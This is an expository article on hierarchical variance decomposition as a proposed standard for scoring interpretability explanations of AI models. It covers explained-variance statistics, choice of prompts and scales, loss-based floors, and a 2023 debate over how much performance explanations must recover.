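# Hierarchical variance decomposition as a standard for explanations of AI model behaviour

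## What the criterion asks for and the statistics it uses

Interpretability research tries to find out what trained AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. Developers choose how a neural network learns but do not write the rules it ends up with, so researchers have to work out those rules by experimenting with inputs and outputs or examining the network's internals.

Explanations of a model's internals start from activations. An activation is the list of numbers that one part of the network computes while processing a particular input. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to address this by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions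 from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to match the original activation closely while using few directions. Researchers then try to interpret each direction by reading the text that activates it most.

These tools, and plain experiments on inputs, produce explanations that differ greatly in detail. An explanation of refusals could be "The model refuses requests about explosives" or a map of the few dozen components that carry a refusal through the network. Hierarchical variance decomposition is a proposed standard for judging such explanations as a series. A coarse explanation should account for most of the variation in the model's behaviour, and each finer explanation should account for part of the variation that remains. Each explanation in the series is called a level, and it must be precise enough to predict the model's behaviour. There is no agreed value for "most", but it must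 be more than half.

One appeal of the criterion is that it would put different kinds of explanation on a common scale. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers now judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering methods by how far they change the output. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that together produce a behaviour. If every explanation were scored by the percentage of variance it explains in the same behaviour, researchers could compare a one-sentence rule directly with a circuit.

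The scale also gives credit for partial explanations, which an all-or-nothing test would reject. One example is the typical circuit, which explains 60–80% of behavioural variance according to the same survey. The survey gives no source for that range, so the figure is closer to a rule of thumb than a measurement. Because the percentages must add up to 100, researchers who report how much the levels explain also report how much is left unexplained. That would be a change, since according to the survey, papers often show selected examples and may leave out the failures.

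No AI laboratory or standards body appears to have adopted the criterion in this form, but it builds on existing practice. The statistics are textbook material, several evaluation studies already decompose the variance in language models' answers, and interpretability researchers already report unexplained variance for their reconstructions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives some support to the emphasis on levels. It warns against assuming that a phenomenon exists at whatever level a method happened to return promising results, and recommends testing adjacent levels. Some of its evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can still decode task variables from the activity of a population of cells after excluding the cells that respond to those variables individually. An account in terms of single neurons would therefore miss the organisation.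 The paper also asks researchers to state precisely what they want to explain, which is necessary before calculating the statistics.

### Behaviour as a measured quantity

A behaviour has to be measured before its variation can be split into percentages, so Barez and colleagues define a behaviour by a set of prompts that exercise it and a metric that turns the model's response to each prompt into a single number. An explanation is an attempt to predict how that number varies from prompt to prompt, and its score will depend on which prompts are in the set.

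To study a chat model's tendency to refuse requests, for example, a researcher measures the probability that the model refuses each request and converts it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of complying. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of refusal, +3 means about a 95% chance, and −3 about 5%.

Suppose that three things move this number away from zero:

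- The topic shifts it by +3 or −3 (explosives against gardening, say).
- The wording shifts it by +1 or −1.
- Small details, such as punctuation, shift it by +0.5 or −0.5.

Each shift is as likely to go up as down, and the three are independent. A request on a sensitive topic (+3), in polite wording (−1), with a detail that makes refusal slightly more likely (+0.5), totals 2.5. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and real refusals are surely more complicated.

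### Variance, explained share and FVU

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. In the refusal example, the mean is 0 and the eight equally likely values are ±4.5, ±3.5, ±2.5 and ±1.5, so the total variance is (20.25 + 12.25 + 6.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 10.25.

An explanation gives a predicted value for every prompt. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error of those predictions divided by the total variance. The explained share, or R², is one minus the FVU. Someone who knows only the topic, and predicts +3 or −3 accordingly, is wrong by 1.5 on half the prompts and by 0.5 on the other half. The average squared error is 1.25, so the FVU is 1.25 / 10.25, or 12.2%, and the explained share is 87.8%.

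Because variance is based on squares, shares of variance exaggerate the difference between large and small effects. The topic moves the log-odds six times as far as the small details do, but its variance is 36 times theirs (9 against 0.25). The details' 2.4% share therefore makes their effect look smaller than it is.

Researchers compute FVU in different ways, even for the same tool. In a forum post about SAE evaluations, StefanHex pointed out code that computes a ratio for each sample and then averages the ratios, and preferred dividing by the variance of the whole dataset. The criterion requires the whole-dataset version because total squared error splits cleanly into parts (as shown below), while an average of ratios generally does not.

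It also matters which variance is in the denominator. For an SAE, the FVU is normally the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, divided by the average squared distance between the activation and its mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the literature uses "dark matter" for several different quantities describing what SAEs leave out, and that these have different denominators and test different properties. An SAE with an FVU of 10% has reproduced 90% of the variance in some activations, but we can't infer from that alone what share of the variance in refusals it accounts for.

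### What a variable could explain and what one model of it does explain

People confuse two meanings of "Topic explains 87.8% of the variance", which can refer either to the best possible prediction from the topic or to the predictions that one particular rule or regression makes from it.

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average behaviour over all prompts that share the same value of the variable. *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, an online explainer, uses cubes of water to show that the explained share can change with the fit even when the variable is equally informative. A cube's side length determines its volume, apart from measurement noise, so a fit that cubes the side length explains nearly all the variance in volume. The best straight line explains a good part of the variance but leaves a substantial remainder. A badly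 chosen straight line does worse than always guessing the mean volume, which pushes the FVU above 1 and the explained share below zero.

In the refusal model, likewise, an explanation that names the right topics but underrates their effect, predicting ±1.5 where the truth is ±3, has an average squared error of 3.5 and an explained share of 65.9%. One that gets the direction backwards scores about −263%. Topic still accounts for 87.8% of the variance in both cases. With enough prompts to make sampling error negligible, the share a fitted model explains is a lower limit on what its variables could explain.

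Sometimes a researcher can estimate the ideal share without fitting a model. The explainer gives the example of identical twins who grew up apart. Under the usual assumptions of twin studies, the correlation between the twins' IQs estimates the share of variance that genes account for, without anyone measuring a gene. A dataset of 32 pairs gives about 79%. A researcher can do the same with prompts by repeatedly drawing two random requests on the same topic, with wording and details chosen separately. The correlation between the two requests' log-odds of refusal is 9 / 10.25, which is 87.8% again.

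The criterion scores explanations as stated, so its percentages measure how much variance a particular fit explains. The ideal share, the most that any account using the same variables could explain, is still useful because it helps distinguish an irrelevant variable from a poor account of a relevant one. Either can cause a low score, but they need different fixes.

### Why nested levels add up

Two explanations are nested when the finer one contains the coarser one as a special case. For example, an explanation by topic and wording contains the explanation by topic alone, because setting the effect of wording to zero gives the topic-only explanation. Each group of prompts that share a topic and a wording also lies entirely within one topic group.

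Nesting is what allows the shares to add up, and the proof is short. Call the behaviour Y and its overall mean m. Let T be the average of Y over all prompts with the same topic, and W the average over all prompts with the same topic and the same wording. For any prompt,

Y − m = (T − m) + (W − T) + (Y − W).

This holds trivially, since T and W cancel. Now square both sides and average over all prompts. The right-hand side gives three squared terms and three cross-products, and every cross-product averages to zero:

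- **(T − m)(W − T).** Inside one topic group, T − m is a constant. The wording averages W scatter around the topic average T, with positive and negative differences that cancel, so the product averages to zero in every topic group.
- **(T − m)(Y − W) and (W − T)(Y − W).** Inside one topic-and-wording group, both T − m and W − T are constants, and Y scatters around W with differences that cancel. This step needs nesting. If a fine group straddled two topics, T would not be constant within it.

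Only the squares survive:

Var(Y) = average of (T − m)² + average of (W − T)² + average of (Y − W)².

This is the law of total variance for two nested groupings. In the usual notation, where E[·] is an average and a vertical bar means "given", it reads

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | topic]) + E[Var(E[Y | topic, wording] | topic)] + E[Var(Y | topic, wording)].

The first term is the variance between topics, the second is the variance between wordings within a topic, and the third is the variance that remains once topic and wording are fixed. In the refusal example, they are 9, 1 and 0.25. Dividing each by the total of 10.25 gives its share. The share that a level adds to those already included is its increment, and the variance left after the finest available level is the remainder.

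| Finest level in place | Variance it adds | Increment | Explained share so far | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 9 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Topic and wording | 1 | 9.8% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Topic, wording and details | 0.25 | 2.4% | 100% | 0% |

If a researcher stops at wording, 2.4% of the variance is left unexplained. Including the details accounts for the rest, because the example contains no randomness.

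The protection against double counting shows up when the variables overlap. Suppose the sensitive topics always came with the wording that raises refusals, and the harmless topics always with the wording that lowers them. Topic and wording would then shift the log-odds together, by ±4, and the total variance would be 16.25. Topic alone would explain 98.5% of it. So would wording alone, and the two figures add up to 197%, which is nonsense. The nested calculation gives topic 98.5%, wording an increment of zero and the details 1.5%. Wording earns credit only for departures from the topic average, and here there are none. (Had wording gone first, it would have collected the 98.5%; levels without a natural order make this a real difficulty.)

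The derivation used conditional means, which are the best possible predictions at each level, so no increment could be negative. With fitted explanations, the increments still sum to the finest level's explained share, because each is the difference between the scores of neighbouring levels. But a poor explanation at a fine level can predict worse than the coarser one before it, which makes its increment negative.

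The argument extends to more than two groupings. *The circadian oscillator analysed at the single‐transcript level*, a study of gene expression, applies a version with three conditioning variables, following earlier work by Bowsher and Swain. It decomposes the variance in the number of messenger RNA molecules in a cell by conditioning successively on variables such as time and cell area. The remaining variance is the noise of transcription itself.

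### Coarse levels in measurements of real models

Several studies have used decompositions of this kind to grade language models rather than explanations of them. In the study closest to the criterion, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) asked five open models for numerical estimates on everyday matters such as transport and personal finance. They varied what the user wanted to know by changing a key value in the question, and varied the wording by translating each question through a chain of languages and back into English. They sent each prompt to the models repeatedly and collected about 1.77 million valid answers. They then split the variance of the answers into three shares that sum to one: a share for intent, a share for wording within an intent, and a residual for variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

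Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in the smaller LLaMA models and around 50% in the larger ones. If intent is treated as a coarse level, the explanation "the answer depends on what the user wants" would fail the criterion's first demand for the small models and be borderline for the large ones. Wording also accounted for little of the variance in the small models. Most of it was between repeated answers to an identical prompt, which no explanation based only on the prompt could have predicted.

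*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in whether a model answers a benchmark question correctly into two parts. The first is variance between questions, some of which are consistently harder for the model. The second is variance within a question, when typos, extra spaces or paraphrases change whether the model gets it right. The within-question part was about half of the total in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. "Some questions are hard for this model" is therefore a reasonable coarse explanation for the commercial models and a marginal one for many of the others. The team ran each prompt only once, so the within-question part also includes any randomness in the model's answers, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

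*ReasonBENCH* (2025) comes closest to a long ordered series. It enters the benchmark and the system first, then their interaction, item difficulty, the interaction of system and item, the effect of repeating a run, and finally token count. Because of this order, any variance that the structure of the task and token use could both explain is credited to the structure of the task. These factors left 24.8% of the variance unexplained in a comparison of reasoning strategies and 26.7% in a comparison of models. Repeat effects explained only about 1%, which the paper interprets as a sign that rerun noise is minor. That interpretation may be too quick, because a repeat effect within a given benchmark and system seems to capture only shifts that a whole rerun shares. Chance variation on single items would then be part of the unexplained variance.

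## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the scale

The explained share depends on what researchers measure, which prompts they collect and what scale they use for the result. Changing these choices can change the share a great deal, even when the AI model and the explanation stay the same. Researchers make them before scoring any explanation, and someone who wanted a high percentage could often get one from the choices alone.

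How much of the variance prompts explain can depend on the behaviour chosen. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variance in models' output among the prompt, the choice of model and chance variation between samples. Prompts explained 36.43% of the variance in originality but only 4.22% of the variance in fluency, meaning the quantity of output. "It depends on the prompt" is therefore a reasonable partial explanation of originality, but it explains almost nothing about fluency.

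Something similar happens with question answering. Differences between questions made up about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured the logit of the next token, which is the raw score a model gives a word or word fragment before converting the scores to probabilities. The paper regressed these logits on the question and the prompt template, the standard text around the question. The template explained much more of the variance than the question did in every model except two small versions of GPT-2. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the choice of behaviour is probably not the only reason their results differ.

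### The mix of prompts

In the refusal example, half of the prompts were on sensitive topics. Suppose instead that 99% of the prompts are about gardening and 1% are about explosives. The model has not changed, and topic, wording and details have the same effects as before, but topic now hardly varies. If a fraction p of the prompts comes from one topic and the rest from the other, the variance between topics is 36p(1 − p), which is 9 for an even split and about 0.36 for a 99-to-1 split.

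| Prompts on the commoner topic | Topic variance | Topic's share | Wording's share | Details' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 3.24 | 72.2% | 22.3% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.36 | 22.2% | 62.3% | 15.6% |

A coarse explanation is required to account for most of the variance. The topic level easily does so on the balanced prompts but fails to on the most lopsided set. Its predictions are nevertheless equally accurate in all three rows, with a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1.12 units of log-odds.

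The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives the general formula in a blog post, *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012). If Y equals a + bX plus noise, then

R² = b²v / (b²v + s),

where v is the variance of X and s is the variance of the noise. As v shrinks, R² goes to 0, and as v grows, R² goes to 1, although X and Y have the same relationship throughout. In the refusal example b is 3 and s is 1.25 (wording and details together), while v falls from 1 to 0.04 as the prompts become lopsided.

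### Achen's objection and the case for a fixed set of prompts

Political scientists had this argument decades ago. In 1977, Christopher Achen wrote that "the same structure can yield any R2", depending on how much the independent variables vary. Figueiredo Filho, Silva and Rocha quote the passage in *What is R2 all about?*, where Achen concludes that a relationship isn't necessarily weak when R² is small or strong when it is large. By 1982 he was calling R² a "Mulligan Stew" of causal strength, goodness of fit and the variance of the independent variable, a line Kellermann repeats in *Fun with R2*. According to *The R-Squared* (1991), Achen wanted researchers to replace R² with the standard error of the regression. That measure is close to the root-mean-square error above, which stayed the same when the mix of prompts changed.

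King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, describes two of Achen's scatter plots. The points fit the regression line equally well in both, but R² is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, because X varies more in the second. In King's own example, three data points give a slope of 0.25 and an R² of 0.25. Adding a fourth point, far from the others but exactly on the line, raises R² to 0.96 without changing the slope or the total squared error. (King reports the standardised coefficient, whose square is R² when there is only one explanatory variable.) A researcher could raise an interpretability score in the same way, by adding a few extreme prompts that every explanation gets right.

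Achen's objection concerns comparisons across samples. If everyone scores explanations on one fixed, published set of prompts, nobody gains an advantage from a more varied sample. Even King, who is mostly critical of R², accepts it as a convenient measure for comparing equations with different explanatory variables and the same dependent variable. The levels of a series meet that condition, since they all predict one model's behaviour on the same prompts.

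Shares of variance are not directly comparable between two AI models, even on the same prompts. For example, topic might shift the log-odds by 3 in both models, while wording shifts them by 3 in the second model and by less in the first. Topic could then explain 88% of the variance in the first model and 49% in the second, although its effect is the same size in both. A comparison between models therefore needs the effect sizes or the root-mean-square errors alongside the shares.

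Even with a published set of prompts, the right mix depends on the purpose of the study. A balanced set suits a study of what the model responds to. A sample of real traffic is better for predicting what users will see, though it may contain very few of the requests that most worry safety researchers. A sensible compromise is to publish the effects and the variances within each group of prompts, so that readers can work out the shares for their own mix, as in the table above.

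### Probability or log-odds

In percentage points, a rise in a model's refusal rate from 1% to 5% is the same size as a rise from 50% to 54%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of unsanctioned behaviour, uses this pair of changes to argue for measuring in odds. The first change multiplies the odds of refusal by 5.2 (from 1:99 to 5:95), and the second by only 1.17 (from 50:50 to 54:46). In log-odds the changes are 1.65 and 0.16. The first is about ten times as large, and because variance uses squares, it counts for about a hundred times as much.

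Another, more general reason not to model probabilities with straight lines is that the effect of a change can depend on the starting point. In King's example, an extra $1,000 of income makes little difference to the chance that a child attends college if the family earns $1 million or $500, but it can matter a lot if the family can almost afford the fees. The probability of attending therefore follows an S-shaped curve as income rises. If the log-odds of attending rise steadily with income, plotting them instead of the probability gives a straight line.

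Converting the refusal example from log-odds to probabilities raises topic's share from 87.8% to 97.6% and cuts wording's increment from 9.8% to 1.6%, because most of the requests have a refusal probability near 0 or 1, where wording can change it only slightly. The conversion also creates an interaction, so an explanation that adds up the effects is exact in log-odds but wrong in probabilities. On a sensitive topic, the small details change the probability by 0.9 percentage points either way if the wording encourages refusal, and by 5.3 points if it discourages refusal.

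Log-odds have drawbacks too. A change from one refusal in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a change from 10% to 53%, which makes log-odds a poor choice for predicting how many users will be refused. Also, if a model never refuses a prompt in 20 attempts, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. Researchers can avoid this by reading the probability directly from the model's output (when the answer is a single token) or by fitting a logistic regression to the individual yes-or-no outcomes.

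Log-odds are probably the better default for studying what drives an AI model's choices, and probabilities for forecasting how often a behaviour will occur. Either way, researchers should fix the scale in advance. Scott and Wild (1991), cited by Figueiredo Filho and colleagues, warned that R² is particularly inappropriate for comparing statistical models that transform the outcome differently.

### Loss, divergence and the share of deviance explained

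Researchers can also score an explanation by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. One difficulty is that some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. As *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) sets out, the average loss (or cross-entropy) is the sum of two parts:

average loss = divergence + entropy.

The entropy is the loss that even the true probabilities would have. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. For an explanation whose predictions are four percentage points too low, the measures compare as follows.

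| Measure of error | Predicts 1%, truth is 5% | Predicts 50%, truth is 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in probability | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Squared error in log-odds | 2.72 | 0.026 |
| Average loss | 0.240 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | 0.041 | 0.0032 |

The second prediction has a much higher loss, but nearly all of that loss is entropy. Divergence subtracts the entropy, and by that measure the first error is 13 times the second. This ratio falls between the ratios on the probability and log-odds scales. Divergence also works for a model's whole distribution over possible next tokens, so researchers don't need to reduce the output to one probability first.

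For this kind of score, the analogue of R² is the share of deviance explained. Deviance is twice the gap in log-likelihood between a fitted model and a benchmark, usually a "saturated" model that fits every observation as closely as possible. The share is one minus the ratio of the explanation's deviance to the trivial prediction's deviance. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) shows that, for generalized linear models, this share equals an R² built from KL divergence. The share is also proportional to the likelihood-ratio statistic, which statisticians use to test whether a larger model fits better than a smaller one nested inside it. When errors are normally distributed, the deviance is the sum of squared errors, so the share equals ordinary R².

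Nested levels need a replacement for the law of total variance, and the chain rule for information provides one. Write H(R) for the entropy of the refusal decision, and H(R | topic) for the average entropy that remains once the topic is known. Then

H(R) = [H(R) − H(R | topic)] + [H(R | topic) − H(R | topic, wording)] + H(R | topic, wording).

The equation holds because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful because neither bracket can be negative, since extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. The first bracket is the information that topic carries about refusal, and the second is the information that wording adds. *Analysis of Deviance for Hypothesis Testing in Generalized Partially Linear Models* (2020) gives a matching identity for fitted models, in which the divergence from the data to a simple model equals the divergence from the data to a better model plus the divergence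 between the two models. For a linear fit with normal errors, these three divergences are the total, residual and regression sums of squares. As with variance, an explanation that gets the probabilities wrong can still have a negative increment.

In the refusal example with balanced topics, the entropy is 0.693 (in natural-log units). Topic removes 0.428 of it, wording 0.024 and details 0.008. The last 0.234 is the randomness in whether the model refuses a particular prompt. If the researcher compares predicted probabilities with the model's true probabilities, this randomness is excluded, and topic accounts for 93.2% of the remaining 0.459. If the researcher scores single yes-or-no outcomes, the randomness stays in the denominator and topic accounts for 61.7%. The 61.7% is McFadden's R², one of several "pseudo" R²s for models where the usual one doesn't apply. *A Coefficient of Determination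 for Probabilistic Topic Models* (2019) repeats a standard warning that different pseudo R²s can give very different values, so a report should name the one it uses.

Information has one clear advantage over variance, which is that it doesn't require a mean. According to a comment under *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, explained variance treats variability as distance from the mean. If a model can refuse, comply or ask a clarifying question, those three responses have no natural mean, but their entropy is well defined.

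### Two formulas for FVU

A researcher who has settled on squared error can still get two different answers for the FVU. The ratio of averages, which *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses, divides by the variance of the whole dataset, while the average of ratios divides sample by sample first. Here are both for the topic-only explanation of refusals, on the balanced prompts:

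| True log-odds | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4.5 | ±3 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 0.11 |
| ±3.5 | ±3 | 0.25 | 12.25 | 0.02 |
| ±2.5 | ±3 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.04 |
| ±1.5 | ±3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 10.25 | 0.29 |

The ratio of averages is 12.2%, as before, while the average of ratios is 29.3%. Most of the 29.3% comes from the prompts at ±1.5, which have small denominators because they are close to the mean. A prompt exactly at the mean would require dividing by zero.

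The ratio of averages is the version that splits into levels, but it has the opposite weakness, because whatever varies most dominates it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case inside language models. A few activations are so large that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that they studied lies along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce that direction almost perfectly, and its overall FVU is a weighted average:

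FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU for everything else),

where w is the direction's share of the variance. In the Qwen-2.5-7B model, w is so close to 1 that the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the rest unexplained. The headline figure understated the error outside the direction by a factor of about 890.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) deals with the same problem by excluding the tokens that cause it. Fewer than one in a thousand tokens are excluded, but in some layers of Qwen3-8B they account for essentially all of the squared reconstruction error. Without them, the SAEs scored nearly the same on two different collections of text. This suggests that shares don't always change as much with the choice of inputs as they do in the refusal example. Researchers who score behaviour could likewise recalculate the share without the few prompts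 that have the most extreme values.

### Turning open-ended text into a number

When a model writes an essay or carries out a long task, there is often no single probability to measure. Researchers first have to score the text, using human coders with a written scheme or another language model as a judge. The explained share is then a share of the variance in those scores, which also depend on how the coders or the judge model tend to score.

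*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how large that contribution can be. Language models from several providers scored the same set of calls on qualities such as sentiment and integrity. The paper split the variance in the scores into differences between calls, systematic differences between providers, and a residual from particular models scoring particular calls unusually high or low. On average, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance. The figure was 74% for sentiment, 13% for integrity and 4% for a measure of how specific the language was. Using a single model as the judge would hide this disagreement without removing it, and an explanation that predicted that model's scores well might be explaining how the model scores rather than the behaviour being scored.

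Asking a narrow question can reduce judging errors. Järviniemi and colleagues asked their judges about concrete acts, such as whether the model had suppressed a particular message, and revised the instructions until misclassifications were rare. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random sources of error, such as the item, the phrasing of the prompt and the rerun, from fixed choices, such as the judge model, its temperature setting and the scoring method. Averaging over more items, phrasings and reruns reduces only the random error, so the paper recommends changing the fixed choices and reporting how much the result changes. For an explained share, that would mean recalculating it with a second judge and publishing both percentages.

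## Setting what counts as zero and as complete explanation

A percentage needs two fixed points. For an explained share, these are the floor, which is the trivial prediction that scores 0%, and the ceiling, which is the most that any explanation could account for. Whether "error" means average squared error or average loss, the general formula is

score = (floor's error − explanation's error) / (floor's error − lowest achievable error).

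Ordinary R² uses a constant guess of the mean as the floor and zero as the lowest achievable error. The table below scores three explanations from the refusal example against that floor and two others. The "damaged model" floor is much worse than guessing, with an invented average squared error of 100. The "topic rule" floor would suit a researcher who thinks "It refuses sensitive topics" is too obvious to earn any credit.

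| Floor | Floor's squared error | Topic, effect underrated (error 3.5) | Topic (error 1.25) | Topic and wording (error 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 100 | 96.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Constant guess of the mean | 10.25 | 65.9% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| Topic rule | 1.25 | −180% | 0% | 80% |

The choice of floor never changes the order of the explanations, so it doesn't matter when we only want to know which of two explanations is better. But the criterion requires the coarsest level to account for most of the variance. When the floor is a damaged model, almost any explanation meets that requirement, because a low floor gives nearly all of the credit to whichever level comes first. Even the explanation that halves the effect of topic gets 96.5%, and including wording in the correct topic rule adds only one percentage point.

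Every level contains the constant guess as a special case, with all the effects set to zero, and the law of total variance also starts from the mean. The constant guess is therefore the natural floor for a behaviour measured as a single number, such as the log-odds of refusal. The floor for a model's predictions of text is less settled.

### Floors for predicting text

A language model's loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. To test an explanation of one part of a network, researchers often replace that part with whatever the explanation predicts it would compute, and see how much the loss rises. They report the result as loss recovered, using one of several floors:

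- **A constant guess** gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss is ln 50,000, or 10.8.
- **Word frequencies** give common words a higher probability than rare ones but ignore the context.
- **Word pairs** also take account of the previous word.
- **An untrained network** has random weights, and its loss is usually close to that of the constant guess.
- **A network with a part knocked out** is the trained model with that part's output replaced by something uninformative.

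Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 3.0, and that replacing one layer with its explanation raises this to 3.5. With invented losses for the floors, the scores would be:

| Floor | Floor's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess or untrained network | 10.8 | 93.6% |
| Word frequencies | 7.5 | 88.9% |
| Word pairs | 5.5 | 80.0% |
| The same layer knocked out | 3.6 | 16.7% |

The last row is low because the other layers do most of the text prediction, and scores measured from the other floors include that prediction. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report a real example in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They replaced one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, which imitates a layer using many units that are mostly inactive. They then generated a one-sentence explanation for each unit and had another language model predict the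 unit's activity from the sentence. The modified model's loss was about the same as when they set the layer's output to zero, so the sentences explained almost nothing measured against that floor. They would surely have scored well against word frequencies, because the modified model still predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data.

A component can be "knocked out" in several ways. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that some studies replace its values with zeros while others add random noise, and that there is no consensus on the best practice. Zeros can set a very low baseline if the rest of the network never receives them in normal use. A stricter choice would be the constant output that increases the loss least, which plays the same role as the mean does for squared error.

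An untrained network can also provide a baseline for scores other than loss. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then tried to pick out the text that activated each SAE feature, using the feature's explanation. Scores were similar for the trained and randomised networks. Both scored well above a control in which the network received random inputs in place of the text. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes something the model learned.

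People who inspected the features directly saw more of a difference. The researcher Sam Marks described training SAEs on a randomised Pythia 70M in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka. The most interesting features each responded to a single token, and most of the others fired on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. The automated scores may be similar because single-token features are easy to explain. Either way, researchers should measure an untrained network's score instead of assuming it is zero.

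### Vaintrob's argument about precision

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, argues that we can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". His main example is the n-gram model, a lookup table that predicts the next token from how often each continuation followed the last few tokens in a collection of text. If an untrained network counts as zero, n-grams of up to three or four tokens explain almost all of the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model. Yet nobody would say that the table explains Llama, since it can run on a personal computer and its loss is worse than that of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

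Asking for perfect precision is no better. The training data are a noisy, finite sample, training involves random choices, and a network can often only approximate the function it is implementing. Networks can also use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples. Each memorised example improves the loss slightly, so an explanation of the whole loss would have to describe them all. Measuring the loss on new text only partly solves this. If fans have posted the same quotation from an obscure novel on a few dozen websites, memorising it will help with new text too. Vaintrob would let an explanation say that the model has memorised some quotations of this kind, without listing them.

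His proposal is to choose the precision explicitly, using weaker versions of the same model:

1. Pick a loss somewhere between the untrained network's and the trained model's.
2. Make a weakened version of the model that has this loss.
3. Run the interpretability experiment on the weakened version.

To get weaker versions of the model, Vaintrob prefers to sample random weights close to the trained ones, using an algorithm (Langevin SGD) that mixes ordinary training steps with noise. This should remove circuits that take a lot of information to specify and do little to reduce the loss, which would include most memorised details. He estimates that the sampling takes more compute than fine-tuning the model but less than retraining it. Checkpoints saved during training could also serve as weaker versions, but models often learn narrow habits before general ones, and he wants the general ones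 to survive the longest.

He offers this as a suggestion and doesn't report trying it. He is also unsure that loss is the best measure of precision, partly because fine-tuning changes a model's loss in unpredictable ways. A commenter added that some algorithms might appear only above a certain scale. An explanation of such an algorithm would do best near that scale and worse on either side, which would make the choice of precision less natural than it looks.

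The n-gram example is a weaker objection to a series of levels than to a single explanation. An n-gram table would be a good coarse level, since the criterion also requires finer levels that account for what the table misses. But if an untrained network counts as zero, everything that makes Llama better than a lookup table has to fit into the last few percentage points. We can spread those points out by using weakened models. A coarse level should account for nearly all of the behaviour of a badly weakened model, and each finer level for nearly all of that of a less weakened one.

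### The 2023 dispute over 99 per cent

About a year before Vaintrob's post, Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris debated how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover. OpenAI's leading model was then GPT-4, which was far stronger than GPT-2 small, released in 2019. Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance if zero is set at the performance of a network with parts replaced by their average output. An explanation could therefore recover a high percentage of performance without covering the parts of the model "that are actually smart".

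Greenblatt roughly estimated that if zero is set at word or word-pair frequencies, recovering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He said he should double-check the numbers. An explanation that recovered 90% might then cover only abilities that weaker models already had, and he was interested in what GPT-4 had gained. He concluded that explaining the important parts of GPT-4 would require recovering about 99%.

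Nanda was not convinced that researchers need anything like 99%. He thought explaining an important part of a mechanism, or the gist of it, might be useful. He found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right. If so, an explanation could cover some of those places without a high average score.

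They also disagreed about two attention heads that researchers had studied closely. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again, so "Harry" leads to "Potter" if the full name has already appeared. Shlegeris suggested that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of these heads, by his favourite measure of how much of what is going on has been explained. Nanda thought that was far too low. He proposed replacing the heads with code that performs strict induction, and comparing the loss with that of a network whose heads give only their average output. Shlegeris guessed that induction would explain 10–20% of the loss on that test. Greenblatt agreed, citing his team's own experiments.

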